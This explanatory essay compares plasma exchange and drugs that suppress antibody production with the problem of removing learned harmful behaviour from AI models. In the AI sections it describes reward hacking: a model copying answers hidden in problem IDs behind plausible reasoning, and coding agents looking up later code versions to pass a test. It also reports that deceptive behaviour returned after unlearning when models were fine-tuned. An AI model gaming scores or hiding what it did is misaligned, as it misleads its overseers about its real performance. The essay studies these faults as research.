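# Plasma exchange as a model for removing harmful learned behaviour from AI systems

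## Antibodies, learned behaviours and the claim that links them

Plasma exchange, or plasmapheresis, is a medical procedure that replaces a patient's plasma, the liquid part of the blood, with another fluid. Physicians use it against several diseases in which the patient's own antibodies cause the damage, because removing the plasma also removes those antibodies. It is the quickest established way to clear them from the blood. But it does not affect the cells that make them, and in most chronic diseases of this kind the antibodies return unless drugs also suppress their production. In *The effect of frequent plasmapheresis in a patient with anti-glomerular basement membrane*, Tian, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain that the exchange clears existing antibodies, while the drugs stop immune cells from making new ones.

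Researchers who train AI language models face a similar problem. A model can pick up a harmful behaviour during training, and although its developers can often train the behaviour away, it sometimes comes back. Physicians have long had to treat removing existing antibodies and stopping the production of new ones as separate jobs, and the same separation might help with models.

### Antibodies and the cells that make them

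An antibody is a large Y-shaped protein that binds to one particular target. The target, or antigen, is usually a piece of a bacterium or virus. Antibodies either block it directly or mark it for destruction by other parts of the immune system.

Antibodies come from B cells, a type of white blood cell. Each B cell carries a single kind of antibody on its surface. If that antibody fits an antigen, and a second type of white blood cell (the helper T cell) supplies a confirming signal, the B cell divides, and many of its descendants become plasma cells. A plasma cell does little except make antibody, and it can release several thousand copies a second, all of one kind. Other descendants become memory B cells, which can produce new plasma cells when the same antigen appears again.

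The early part of an immune response produces short-lived plasma cells, while the later part produces plasma cells that can persist in the bone marrow for years, according to the review *Monoclonal Gammopathy in Autoimmune Diseases*. Another review, *Plasmablast Storms*, reports that the long-lived cells survive for decades and withstand conventional immunosuppressive drugs. Persistent inflammation increases the output of short-lived cells and may make it harder for long-lived ones to survive. An antibody in the blood may therefore come from long-lived cells that need no further stimulation, from short-lived cells that B cells keep replacing, or from a mixture of both. The mixture matters for stopping production, but measuring the antibody in the blood does not reveal it.

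Despite their name, long-lived plasma cells sit mainly in the bone marrow, not in the blood plasma, and plasma exchange does not remove them. It does not remove circulating B cells either, because they are white cells. The American College of Rheumatology's *Plasma Exchange (Plasmapheresis)* describes for patients how a machine separates the blood into red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. Only the plasma is discarded, and everything else returns to the patient with the replacement fluid.

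An autoantibody is an antibody that attacks the body's own tissue. B cells whose antibodies bind the body's own proteins arise all the time, and the immune system normally destroys or silences them. Immunologists only partly understand why this sometimes fails, but inherited susceptibility and outside triggers, such as infections or inhaled chemicals, play a role.

### Anti-GBM disease as the running example

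Each year, one or two people per million develop anti-glomerular basement membrane (anti-GBM) disease. The glomeruli are the kidney's tiny filters, and the basement membrane is a thin sheet of protein that supports their blood vessels. Patients make autoantibodies against one component of that sheet, the α3 chain of type IV collagen. The same chain occurs in the air sacs of the lungs. McAdoo and Pusey (2025) report in *Anti-glomerular basement membrane disease* that patients typically lose kidney function fast and that 40% to 60% of them also bleed into the lungs.

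The antibodies bind quickly and tightly to the collagen and activate complement, a set of blood proteins that attack whatever an antibody has marked. This draws in white blood cells, whose enzymes and chemical signals inflame the membrane until it ruptures. It is less clear why the antibodies arise. The stretch of collagen they recognise is normally hidden inside a six-part assembly that chemical crosslinks hold shut. About half of patients also have antibodies against peroxidasin, the enzyme that forms those crosslinks, and McAdoo and Pusey mention the suggestion that these antibodies open the assembly and expose the hidden stretch to the immune system.

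Removing a substance helps only if it causes the harm, and a protein found in sick people might be just a by-product of the illness. In anti-GBM disease, there is direct evidence that the antibodies cause the harm. The review *Rituximab therapy in pemphigus and other autoantibody-mediated diseases* reports that squirrel monkeys rapidly developed the kidney disease after researchers gave them antibodies from patients' blood and diseased kidneys. It also notes that healthy people have antibodies against this collagen, but fewer of them, and they bind less strongly.

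Standard treatment closely follows the claim in the opening paragraph. Plasma exchange removes the autoantibodies, while two kinds of drug suppress their production and reduce inflammation. These are cyclophosphamide, which keeps white blood cells from multiplying, and glucocorticoids, which are steroid hormones. Imlifidase, an enzyme that cuts antibodies apart, removes them faster, within two to six hours, but does not stop the body from making more. It is still in trials, and McAdoo and Pusey warn that patients may need plasma exchange afterwards if antibody levels rebound.

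Anti-GBM disease shows most clearly what an autoantibody does, but chronic autoimmune diseases are a better guide to why autoantibodies return. Fewer than 3% of anti-GBM patients relapse, and most need about three months of cyclophosphamide and no long-term maintenance drugs. Once physicians have suppressed autoantibody production, it usually stays suppressed. Lupus, a disease in which autoantibodies attack many organs, is closer to the chronic pattern. *Plasmablast Storms* recounts studies that followed lupus patients and found the same self-attacking families of B cells year after year, more numerous during flares and fewer in remission.

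### How training changes a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and current models have billions of weights. The weights and the input together determine what the model produces. Programmers don't write the weights by hand, and the weights contain no written instructions such as "answer politely" or "copy the hint".

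Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program computes a loss that measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next. For a prompt x followed by the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

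where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after seeing the prompt and the first. A token that the model rated at 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it rated at 90% adds only 0.11. The program then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. A single correction changes almost nothing. A model acquires its abilities, and its faults, through an enormous number of them.

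The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train a model. The first stage, pretraining, costs the most. Developers spend weeks or months training the model on billions or trillions of examples of text or other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model to read X-rays by training it on a large collection of radiological images.

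Reinforcement learning, by contrast, doesn't require example answers for the model to imitate. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training program shifts the weights so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward may come from human judgements about which answer is better. For mathematics and computer code, it often comes from an automatic check of whether the final answer matches the solution or the program passes its tests. Such checks usually don't assess how the model reached its result.

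A model's weights change when someone trains it further, but not when people use it. Developers often do further training after release to correct faults or keep a product up to date. If the developer has published the weights for download (an "open-weight" model), anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them too.

### A harmful behaviour that a model has learned

A learned harmful behaviour is a tendency that a model acquired in training and that does damage or defeats the model's purpose. Researchers can create one small case at will. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) took 24,379 difficult mathematics problems and put the correct answer in front of each one, disguised as the problem's ID number. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Copying the ID was easier than solving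 the problem and earned the same reward. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, learned to copy the ID, and it failed when the researchers removed the ID or replaced it with a wrong number.

The model's written reasoning revealed little. One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf so that the two Chinese books are together, the two English books are together, and no two of the three mathematics books are adjacent. The right answer is 48. The model set out a sensible-looking method and arrived at 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which equals 96, but it gave the result as 48. It reached the hinted number through an arithmetic error, and a reader who checked only the last line would have marked the answer correct.

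Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used the same setup to measure how much the habit reduces accuracy. They counted an answer as truly correct only if the model still gave it when the hint was false. A model trained on clean problems scored 48.4% on this measure, and one trained with hints scored 5.7%. The second model scored 67.9% when given correct hints, so it would have seemed the better of the two in tests that resembled its training. Ten steps into training with hints, it had still scored 30.5% on the strict measure, so most of the loss came later.

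Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It also happens when nobody has planted a hint. Coding agents have raised their results on a public test of software repair by looking up later versions of the code, which contained the solution. Copying an answer from an ID number is less harmful than deceiving a user or sabotaging a program, but researchers can detect it at once by planting a false hint, whereas testing for deception usually requires someone to judge what the model wrote.

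### What decides whether it returns

The medical claim suggests a general question. When someone has removed a harmful component, what decides whether it returns?

Antibodies are made by cells, so this section distinguishes between removing a harmful component and acting on its source. Removal is any step that lowers the amount of a harmful component already present in blood or in a model. Suppression of production is a continuing measure that keeps the source from making the component again, as a drug does for as long as the patient takes it. Ending the source means destroying or replacing whatever makes the component, after which no continuing measure is needed. Papers on AI often use "suppressing" for what this section calls removal, which blurs the distinction that the medical claim depends on.

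It is unclear whether a model contains anything that should be called a source. The comparison with plasma exchange is only an illustration, because measurements in kidney patients are not evidence about neural networks. The two also differ in ways that matter. For example, plasma cells keep releasing antibody on their own, whereas a stored model does not change until someone trains it. The comparison can still suggest which experiments to run and which results to distinguish.

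One result shows why they need to be kept apart. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), researchers removed deceptive behaviour from open-weight models and then studied how easily ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples reversed the removal. Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations: the removal may have only hidden the behaviour until fine-tuning uncovered it, or the behaviour may have been gone and the new examples taught it again. A few dozen examples seems very little to learn deception from, which favours the first explanation, but the number is hard to interpret without testing how many of the same examples a similar model that had never shown the behaviour would need.

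## How plasma exchange removes antibodies and why they return

Antibodies that return after plasma exchange usually come from two sources. Some seep back into the blood within a day or two from tissues the treatment did not reach, and plasma cells make new ones over weeks. These speeds differ enough that a few well-timed blood samples can separate the two processes, and simple arithmetic describes each. Fine-tuning raises a similar question about whether a behaviour that returns was still in the model or was learned again.

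### One session

The patient usually has a needle in each arm. Blood leaves through one, runs through a machine and returns through the other. Bonnan and Cabre (2012) describe the process in *Plasma Exchange in Severe Attacks of Neuromyelitis Optica*. Staff add an anticoagulant, citrate or heparin, to stop the blood clotting in the tubing. The machine then separates the plasma from the cells, either by spinning the blood in a centrifuge or by filtering it through a membrane that lets proteins through and holds cells back. The cells return to the patient with a replacement fluid, which is either donor plasma or a solution of albumin, the most plentiful protein in normal plasma.

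Bonnan and Cabre say a session lasts two to six hours. Many sessions are at the short end of that range. *Dosing of anti-infective drugs in patients undergoing therapeutic plasma exchange* cites 912 treatments at one centre, with a median length of 120 minutes by centrifuge and 135 minutes by membrane. Foettinger, Pilz and colleagues (2023) followed a protocol that replaced three litres of plasma with three litres of albumin solution in each session (*Immunomodulatory Aspects of Therapeutic Plasma Exchange in Neurological Disorders*).

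Plasma exchange also removes protective antibodies and the proteins that make blood clot, and the albumin solution used as replacement fluid contains neither. According to Bonnan and Cabre, the blood clots poorly for about half a day afterwards. By the second day some clotting factors have recovered, but antithrombin, a protein that limits clotting, recovers more slowly, and until the third day the blood clots too readily. Foettinger and colleagues left one to three days between sessions, depending on how quickly a patient's clotting recovered. *Guidelines on the Use of Therapeutic Apheresis in Clinical Practice*, by Connelly-Smith, Alquist and colleagues, recommends donor plasma for some or all of the replacement fluid when anti-GBM patients are bleeding into their lungs.

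### How much one session removes

The amount of antibody that a session removes depends on how much plasma it exchanges relative to how much the patient has. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Plasma Exchange in Steroid-Responsive Encephalopathy*, estimate a patient's plasma volume in litres as

P = 0.065 × body weight in kilograms × (1 − haematocrit)

where the haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up. A person who weighs 70 kilograms and has a haematocrit of 0.40 has about 2.7 litres of plasma.

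If a machine could drain all 2.7 litres and only then refill the vessels, one plasma volume would take every antibody in the blood with it. No patient would survive that, so the replacement fluid has to go in while the plasma comes out, and the two mix in the bloodstream. As the session goes on, more and more of what the machine draws off is fluid that it put in a short time before. Suppose it worked in ten equal portions. Each portion would remove a tenth of the antibody still present, and after ten of them 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, would remain. With ever smaller portions the remainder approaches 37%. The general formula is

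C = C₀ · e^(−V/P)

where C₀ is the concentration before the session, C the concentration after it, V the volume exchanged and P the plasma volume. One plasma volume removes 63% of the antibody in the blood and 1.4 volumes remove 75%, which are the figures that Jiang and colleagues give. Two volumes would remove 86%. The second volume takes as long as the first and costs as much, but it removes only another 23% of the original antibody, and for most diseases physicians stop at 1 to 1.5 volumes.

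Bonnan and Cabre give a different figure, 50% for one volume, but this is probably a slip. They also say that 1.3 volumes remove about 72%, which agrees with the formula. If one volume removed half, 1.3 volumes would remove only 59%.

Medical Algorithms' *removal of material during plasma exchange* lists the conditions under which the formula holds: the patient's plasma volume stays constant, the fluids mix at once, antibody production does not rise, and no antibody enters the blood from elsewhere in the body. These assumptions are accurate enough over two hours, but during the next two days a lot of antibody enters the blood from other parts of the body.

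### Tissue stores and the need for a course

The autoantibodies in anti-GBM disease are mostly IgG, the most common class of antibody in blood. IgG molecules are small enough to pass slowly through the walls of blood vessels, and a little over half of the body's IgG lies outside the vessels, in the fluid between tissue cells, where plasma exchange does not reach it. IgM, another class, is about six times as heavy and stays mostly in the blood.

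After a session the blood contains less IgG than the tissue fluid, so IgG moves back into the blood until the two balance. If the blood holds 45% of the body's IgG, a one-volume session removes 63% of that, or 28% of the total. The blood level drops to 37% of its starting value, then climbs to 72% as IgG returns from the tissues, even if plasma cells release no new IgG. *Antagonism of the Neonatal Fc Receptor as an Emerging Treatment* reports a larger gap, with one exchange lowering the immunoglobulin (antibody) in the blood by 60% but the body's total stores by only 20%.

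A second session immediately after the first would therefore achieve little, because the first would already have depleted the IgG in the blood. By this arithmetic, exchanging two volumes in one sitting removes 39% of the body's IgG, compared with 49% if IgG from the tissues has time to refill the blood between the two. Jiang and colleagues recommend at least five sessions, 24 to 48 hours apart, within seven to ten days to remove 90% of the initial load, with more if the body makes the antibody quickly.

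Because antibody moves from the tissues into the blood, five one-volume sessions would leave the blood with about 10% of its starting level at the end of the fifth session, rising afterwards to about 19%. If no antibody entered the blood, less than 1% would remain. Foettinger and colleagues found 14% immediately after the last session in patients who had mostly had five. A blood sample taken at that point overstates the benefit of the course, because the level has not yet risen again.

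IgM behaves differently because so little of it lies outside the blood vessels. David, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Research priorities for therapeutic plasma exchange in critically ill patients*, report that a single session with a large exchange volume can remove 86% to 92% of a molecule distributed this way, and that movement from the tissues does not then raise its level again.

In anti-GBM disease, physicians exchange plasma daily instead of waiting two days between sessions, because each day of exposure to the antibody destroys kidney tissue. The guideline by Connelly-Smith and colleagues recommends exchanging 1 to 1.5 plasma volumes a day for two to three weeks, or until the antibody is undetectable, and continuing longer if the level starts to rise again. Most patients who also take immunosuppressive drugs reach undetectable levels within two weeks.

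### Immunoadsorption

Plasma exchange discards everything dissolved in the plasma to remove one kind of antibody. Immunoadsorption, which wastes less, separates the plasma as before, then runs it through a column lined with molecules that bind antibodies and returns the cleaned plasma to the patient, who needs no replacement plasma. Connelly-Smith and colleagues list several such molecules, including protein A, which comes from staphylococcus bacteria, and sheep antibodies against human ones. Staff can regenerate some columns during use, which makes it practical to treat two or three plasma volumes in a session.

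Most immunoadsorption columns bind IgG as a class, including the IgG that protects against infection, because they cannot pick out the harmful antibody. In *Immunoadsorption to remove ß2 adrenergic receptor antibodies in Chronic Fatigue Syndrome CFS/ME*, patients began with IgG in the normal range of 7 to 16 grams per litre and had a median of 0.73 after four sessions, while their IgA and IgM did not change. Columns that target only antibodies against blood groups do exist.

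*Long-Term Outcome of Anti-Glomerular Basement Membrane Antibody Disease Treated with Immunoadsorption* (Biesenbach, Kain and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten patients with anti-GBM disease in Vienna whose immunoadsorption sessions each treated 2.5 to 3 plasma volumes. Each session lowered the anti-GBM antibody by 71% to 86%. The removal formula gives 92% to 95% for that volume, so some antibody probably passed through the column without binding or entered the blood from the tissues during the session.

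In one of these patients, they also distinguished refill from new production. They measured the antibody before and after each session and again halfway to the next, when blood and tissue had come into balance. A rise before the halfway sample could be refill, but any rise between that sample and the next session had to be new antibody. The first session lowered the level from 49.2 to 6.7 units per millilitre. Production had fallen substantially after four sessions and was negligible after five. The patient was also taking steroids and cyclophosphamide, so the result does not show that removal stopped production. The sampling scheme is a good one, but they used it in only one patient.

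Sallee, Resseguier and colleagues (2024), in *Immunoadsorption and Plasma Exchange are Comparable in Anti-Neutrophil Cytoplasmic Antibodies*, compared the two techniques in 38 patients with anti-GBM disease or a related inflammation of the small blood vessels. Immunoadsorption treats more plasma, but over seven sessions the autoantibodies fell by a median of 98% with immunoadsorption and 96% with plasma exchange, a difference that chance could easily produce. Immunoadsorption removed total IgG faster in the early sessions and spared IgA and IgM, but each session took 224 minutes, compared with 104 for plasma exchange. Each hospital chose the technique, so the groups differed from the start, and only seven of the 43 autoantibodies were anti-GBM. Still, the study gives no reason to think that more selective removal lasts longer, and immunoadsorption, like plasma exchange, does not remove the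 plasma cells that make the antibodies.

### Production, breakdown and return

Tissue stores account for the first days of return. Once blood and tissue are in balance, any further rise has to come from new antibody, and a second equation describes it:

dC/dt = production − k · C

The left-hand side is the rate at which the antibody level, C, changes. Each day, plasma cells add a constant amount of antibody and the body breaks down a constant fraction, k, of the antibody present. Before treatment, the level is steady because production equals breakdown. Plasma exchange lowers C but leaves production unchanged. If a course leaves 15% of the antibody, breakdown also falls to 15% of its former amount, so the level rises. Breakdown increases with the level, which slows the rise until production and breakdown balance again at the original level.

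The solution of the equation is

C(t) = C∞ + (C(0) − C∞) · e^(−kt), with C∞ = production / k

where C(0) is the level at the end of removal and C∞ the level at which the antibody finally settles. Removal changes C(0). Only a change in production or in breakdown moves C∞.

The half-life of IgG, the time the body takes to break down half of it, is usually given as about 21 days, which makes k equal to 0.693/21, or 3.3% a day. The half-life varies considerably between people. *Safety and Efficacy of Gammaplex® in Idiopathic Thrombocytopenic Purpura* reports a median of 23.0 days for infused IgG in 25 patients, with a range from 16.5 to 64.8 days.

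The table below uses an idealised calculation to compare a course of removal that leaves 15% of the antibody, drugs that cut production to 10% from the first day, and the two together. All values are percentages of the level before treatment.

| Treatment | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 84 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 15 | 33 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Drugs alone | 100 | 81 | 46 | 16 | 10 |
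| Removal and drugs | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Antibody levels are lower with removal alone for the first 20 days, and lower with drugs alone after that. By day 84 the effect of removal has almost disappeared, while the drugs have nearly reached their full effect. A patient with a slow disease might reasonably take the drugs and wait. In anti-GBM disease, however, kidney survival depends on the first month, when the average antibody level is 69% with drugs alone, 45% with removal alone and 13% with both. This comparison also overstates the drugs' early benefit, because in a hospital they take time to reach their full effect.

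In the equation, the pace of return depends on k, not on the amount produced. If two patients break down antibody at the same rate and one makes twice as much of it, both regain half of what they lost in the same 21 days. An antibody returns quickly when its turnover is rapid, meaning that the body makes and destroys a large share of the supply each day. Canadian Blood Services similarly tells physicians that plasma exchange works best against substances that the body makes slowly.

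### Where real patients depart from the calculation

Antibody levels in the blood can rise faster than the table shows, mainly because antibodies also move back in from the tissues. If the 15% was measured in blood taken at the end of the last session, part of the first week's rise is this refill, which the second equation leaves out. *Kinetics modeling of plasma exchange* (1988) describes a fuller model with separate pools for blood and tissue, movement between them, and production and breakdown.

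Another reason is that the body breaks down IgG more slowly when there is less of it. Cells continually take up plasma proteins and digest them, but a protein called the neonatal Fc receptor rescues much of the IgG and returns it to the blood. Because the number of receptors is limited, they rescue a larger share of the IgG when the total is low. Researchers can observe breakdown by tracking how quickly a small dose of radioactively labelled IgG disappears from the body, and *Parameter Identification for a Model of Neonatal Fc Receptor-Mediated Recycling* uses such data from six people. Slower breakdown has only a modest effect on the return at first. When IgG is at 15% of its starting level, breakdown offsets only 15% of production, so even if breakdown stopped completely, IgG would initially rise less than a fifth faster. Slower breakdown matters more later, and it also works against drugs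 that suppress production, because the antibody already present lasts longer.

A quick return is therefore weak evidence of renewed production. *Treatment of antibody-mediated rejection in heart transplantation* reports that antibodies against the donor's heart rebound within 48 to 72 hours of the last exchange in most patients, and attributes this to the antibody-producing cells, which the exchange leaves untouched. But three days of production at a constant rate would raise antibodies from 37% of their original level to only about 43%, whereas refill from the tissues could raise them to around 70%. Unless the transplant is sharply increasing production, most of the early rebound is probably antibody that was already in the body before the exchange. *Antibody-mediated immunity across the ABO barrier* describes rebound as a mixture of refill, continued release by long-lived plasma cells and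 new output from memory B cells, which overlap in time.

Antibodies can also return more slowly than the table shows. Foettinger and colleagues measured antibodies against vaccines and common infections, not autoantibodies. These were at 14% of their starting level after the course, and recovered to 55% about five weeks later and 101% at 130 days. The equation gives about 75% and 99%. A half-life near 40 days, which is within the range for infused IgG, would fit the five-week figure better, but that figure comes from only six patients and the 130-day figure from only two. As expected, the patients' B-cell counts did not change.

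Repeated plasma exchange can keep an antibody's level down for as long as the sessions continue. Jiang and colleagues describe a 72-year-old woman with Hashimoto's encephalopathy, a brain disorder that occurs with antibodies against the thyroid. Plasma exchange restored her walking and memory, but her symptoms recurred when her physicians cut the sessions to one a week, and she improved when they went back to two. By the arithmetic above, two one-volume sessions a week would keep an IgG antibody at about a quarter of its original level, and one a week at about two-fifths. One case is weak evidence, particularly as it is uncertain whether the thyroid antibodies cause the disorder. But it suggests that, without suppressing antibody production, a patient like her would need sessions of several hours on a machine, with a needle in each arm, twice a week indefinitely.

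### A trial in mild lupus

In *Randomised Trial of Plasma Exchange in Mild Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, Wei, Huston and colleagues (1983) randomly assigned twenty lupus patients to six four-litre plasma exchanges over two weeks or to an identical-looking sham. Neither the patients nor their assessors knew who had received which. Four litres is about one and a half times the plasma volume of a 70-kilogram person, so this was an intensive course.

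Levels of IgG, IgM, IgA and circulating immune complexes (clumps of antibody and antigen) fell significantly in the treated patients, as the removal formula predicts, and stayed the same in the others. Four weeks after treatment they were back at baseline. Antibodies against DNA, which are typical of lupus, often returned to their earlier level before the next session. Constant production with a 21-day half-life cannot restore them in two or three days. The likely explanations are refill from the tissues and a much faster turnover than ordinary IgG has, but Wei and colleagues' measurements do not show which is responsible.

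Patients improved as often and as much after the sham exchange as after the real one. Sixteen of the eighteen who completed the trial were stable or better, so without the sham group it would have looked like a success. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its patients had little room to improve because they were mildly ill and mostly stable. It also provides no evidence about severe lupus. But it shows that a procedure can substantially lower the suspected cause of a disease, by an accepted measure, and leave patients no better off a month later.

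### The dispute over overshoot

Some immunologists have argued that after antibody is removed, its level rises past its starting point. In their view, antibody in the blood restrains the cells that make it, so removing it causes those cells to produce more than before. The equation with constant production cannot account for this overshoot, because in it the level approaches its old value from below and never passes it. For an overshoot, production has to increase or breakdown has to slow.

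The idea comes from experiments on rabbits. Graf and Uhr (1969), in *Regulation of Antibody Formation by Serum Antibody*, removed one specific antibody from rabbits by immunoadsorption and interpreted their results as evidence that antibody in the blood regulates its own formation. In the second part of *Regulation of Antibody Formation by Serum Antibody*, Bystryn, Graf and Uhr (1970) immunised rabbits against two antigens and, 18 to 55 days later, exchanged their blood for that of rabbits immunised against only one of the two. The exchange lowered the antibody that the donors lacked by 50% to 84% and left the other unchanged. The depleted antibody rose quickly for a day or two, then more slowly, and peaked about eight days after the exchange at 48% to 222% above its starting level.

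The rebound was specific to the antibody that Bystryn and colleagues had removed, so a general change in antibody levels could not explain it. They had also injected ready-made antibody against a third antigen beforehand to see how much of the rise came from antibody moving back into the blood. This movement played no major part, and they concluded that the rate of production had probably changed. *Antibody feedback regulation* compares the effect to a booster vaccination.

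In people, the case for overshoot rests on proposed mechanisms and a small number of patients. *Exacerbation of Thymoma-Associated Myasthenia Gravis Following Efgartigimod Treatment* (Kawama, Warabi and colleagues, 2023) cites Dau's 1995 article *Immunologic rebound* for the view that removing antibodies weakens the restraint on their production, activates memory B cells and increases the number of B cells in the blood. It describes two patients with myasthenia gravis, in which autoantibodies attack the receptors through which nerves signal to muscles. Both had taken efgartigimod, a drug that speeds the breakdown of IgG by blocking the neonatal Fc receptor. In one, the autoantibody had fluctuated between 2 and 3 nanomoles per litre for two years and then rose to 69.5, while total IgG remained low. The other patient had a spreading tumour of the thymus, which might itself have caused the increase.

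Physicians have seen the same thing after plasma exchange. In five people with myasthenia gravis, the autoantibody reached a median of about thirteen times its pre-treatment level, typically six weeks after the last session, and four of the five got worse. Refill and ordinary recovery can't explain a rise nearly that large. But the five patients were picked out in retrospect, so their cases don't show how often this happens.

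Prospective studies mostly found no overshoot. Derksen, Schuurman and colleagues (1984) examined fifteen people after plasma exchange: a healthy volunteer, seven patients with diseases unrelated to immunity and seven with immune diseases. They tracked total immunoglobulins, autoantibodies, blood-group antibodies and the response to booster vaccinations, and concluded that overshoot does not generally occur in humans. *Effect of therapeutic plasma exchange on immunoglobulins in myasthenia gravis* (2016) reports on ten patients followed for up to twelve weeks. Exchange lowered their antibodies by 60% to 70%. Three weeks later, the autoantibody and total IgG were still more than 20% below baseline, about the level expected if production had stayed constant. The researchers did not generally observe an overshoot, and the harmful autoantibody did not recover faster than usual.

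Wei and colleagues also saw no rise above baseline. Neither did Foettinger and colleagues, but they took no samples between the end of treatment and about five weeks, so they would have missed a peak like the one in the rabbits at eight days. Together, the human studies suggest that overshoot is uncommon but don't rule it out. Overshoot could occur in one patient in twenty and still fit the description "not generally", and groups of ten or fifteen are too small to detect that rate reliably.

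The dispute affected treatment. Some physicians had recommended giving every plasma-exchange patient cytotoxic drugs, which kill dividing cells, to prevent overshoot. Others thought overshoot could be useful, because the drugs might more easily kill cells that antibody removal had stimulated to divide. Derksen and colleagues found no support for using the drugs to prevent overshoot, but they found that corticosteroids given straight after a course of exchange reduced autoantibody levels. These findings are consistent because, even without overshoot, nearly all of a patient's antibodies return within three months if production continues at its old rate.

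## Drugs that suppress antibody production, and trials with and without removal

Whether an autoantibody stays low after removal depends on which cells make it. Most drugs affect B cells and short-lived plasma cells far more than long-lived plasma cells, so a drug that nearly eliminates the antibody in one patient may barely reduce it in another.

### Which cells each drug acts on

Glucocorticoids are the least selective of these drugs. They bind a receptor inside almost every cell and change which genes the cell uses, which quickly reduces inflammation and weakens both B cells and T cells. McAdoo and Pusey recommend that anti-GBM patients start with a daily dose of 1 milligram of prednisolone per kilogram of body weight, reduce it to 20 milligrams a day by the sixth week and stop by six months.

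Cyclophosphamide acts on dividing cells. The liver converts it into compounds that damage DNA, and a cell with damaged DNA tends to die when it tries to divide. B cells responding to an antigen divide fast, as do the T cells that help them. Long-lived plasma cells have stopped dividing, so most survive. Bone marrow cells that produce blood cells also divide constantly, so physicians stop the drug if the white-cell count falls too low.

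Mycophenolate blocks an enzyme that cells use to make guanine, one of the building blocks of DNA. Most cells can recycle guanine instead, but B and T cells rely heavily on making it, so the drug stops them from multiplying with less harm to other tissues. It is a common long-term treatment for lupus. The evidence for using it in anti-GBM disease consists of single cases and small series, and McAdoo and Pusey suggest it only for the rare patient whose antibodies persist after cyclophosphamide.

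Rituximab is an antibody that binds CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, and marks those cells for destruction. B cells lose CD20 as they turn into plasma cells, so rituximab cuts off the supply of new plasma cells but spares most existing ones, including long-lived ones. An autoantibody whose level falls after rituximab therefore probably came from short-lived cells. McAdoo and Pusey cite a review of 67 anti-GBM patients who took the drug, of whom 91% survived and 67% kept their kidney function. But 93% had also had plasma exchange and 54% had taken cyclophosphamide, so we cannot tell from these figures how much rituximab contributed.

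Plasma exchange removes rituximab from the blood along with the patient's own antibodies, so physicians try to wait 24 to 48 hours after an infusion before the next session. For the same reason, they give cyclophosphamide after a session. Imlifidase, the enzyme that cuts IgG apart, would also cut rituximab, so McAdoo and Pusey advise leaving more than four days between the two.

### Drugs that speed up breakdown

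Drugs that block the neonatal Fc receptor, such as efgartigimod, raise k in the production equation. They do not act on antibody-producing cells, so production is unchanged.

Suppose one drug triples the rate of breakdown and another cuts production to a third. Both eventually lower the antibody to 33% of its old level, but the first works faster because it shortens the half-life from 21 days to seven. After four weeks, the antibody would be at 38% with the first drug and 60% with the second. If the patient then stopped the first drug, the half-life would return to normal and the antibody would climb to about two-thirds of its old level within three weeks. Receptor blockers work like the first drug, so they remove antibody only for as long as the patient takes them. They also lower protective IgG, because the receptor binds useful and harmful antibodies alike.

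### Engineered T cells

CAR-T therapy aims to eliminate the source of the harmful antibodies. Physicians collect T cells from the patient's blood, and a laboratory gives them a gene for an artificial receptor, the chimeric antigen receptor (CAR). In most autoimmune trials this receptor recognises CD19, another protein on B cells. After a few days of chemotherapy to clear existing lymphocytes, the patient receives the engineered cells in a single infusion. These cells multiply and kill B cells throughout the body, including those in lymphatic tissue, which antibody drugs often fail to clear.

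Taubmann, Böltz and colleagues (2025), in *Langzeitverlauf von Effizienz und Sicherheit der CD19-CAR T-Zell-Therapie*, followed the first eleven lupus patients they treated this way in Erlangen, Germany. The patients had severe disease and had already tried a median of six other treatments. All eleven went into remission within six months and stopped all immunosuppressive drugs. After a median follow-up of two and a half years (four at the longest), ten were still in drug-free remission and one had relapsed.

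The engineered cells had mostly disappeared by then, and the B cells had come back after a median of 150 days. The disease did not return with them, as it should have if the treatment had only suppressed the B cells. The new B cells were mostly naive, meaning they had not yet responded to any antigen, and the antibody genes typical of the disease had become less common. *Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-cell (CAR-T) Therapy in Autoimmune Diseases*, a review from September 2026, interprets the return of B cells without disease as restored tolerance of the body's own proteins rather than temporary suppression.

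The treatment spares long-lived plasma cells because they do not carry CD19. Antibodies against DNA fell to normal levels in all eleven patients, while antibodies from vaccination or past infection, such as those against measles and mumps, stayed at protective levels. Short-lived cells had therefore probably made the harmful antibodies, and long-lived cells the protective ones. Results from three of the patients are weaker evidence for this because they needed infusions of donated immunoglobulin, which contains antibodies against measles and mumps.

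Killing cells that carry CD19 might not be enough when long-lived plasma cells make the autoantibody, so some researchers also target BCMA, a protein on plasma cells. Taubmann and colleagues cite a trial of T cells aimed at both proteins, in which 12 of 13 patients with lupus and kidney inflammation reached remission without drugs. Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Bispecific CAR T-cell therapy yields durable responses in treatment-refractory autoimmune diseases* reports a high rate of kidney response with a design that targets BCMA and CD20. Targeting BCMA also puts the cells that make protective antibodies at risk.

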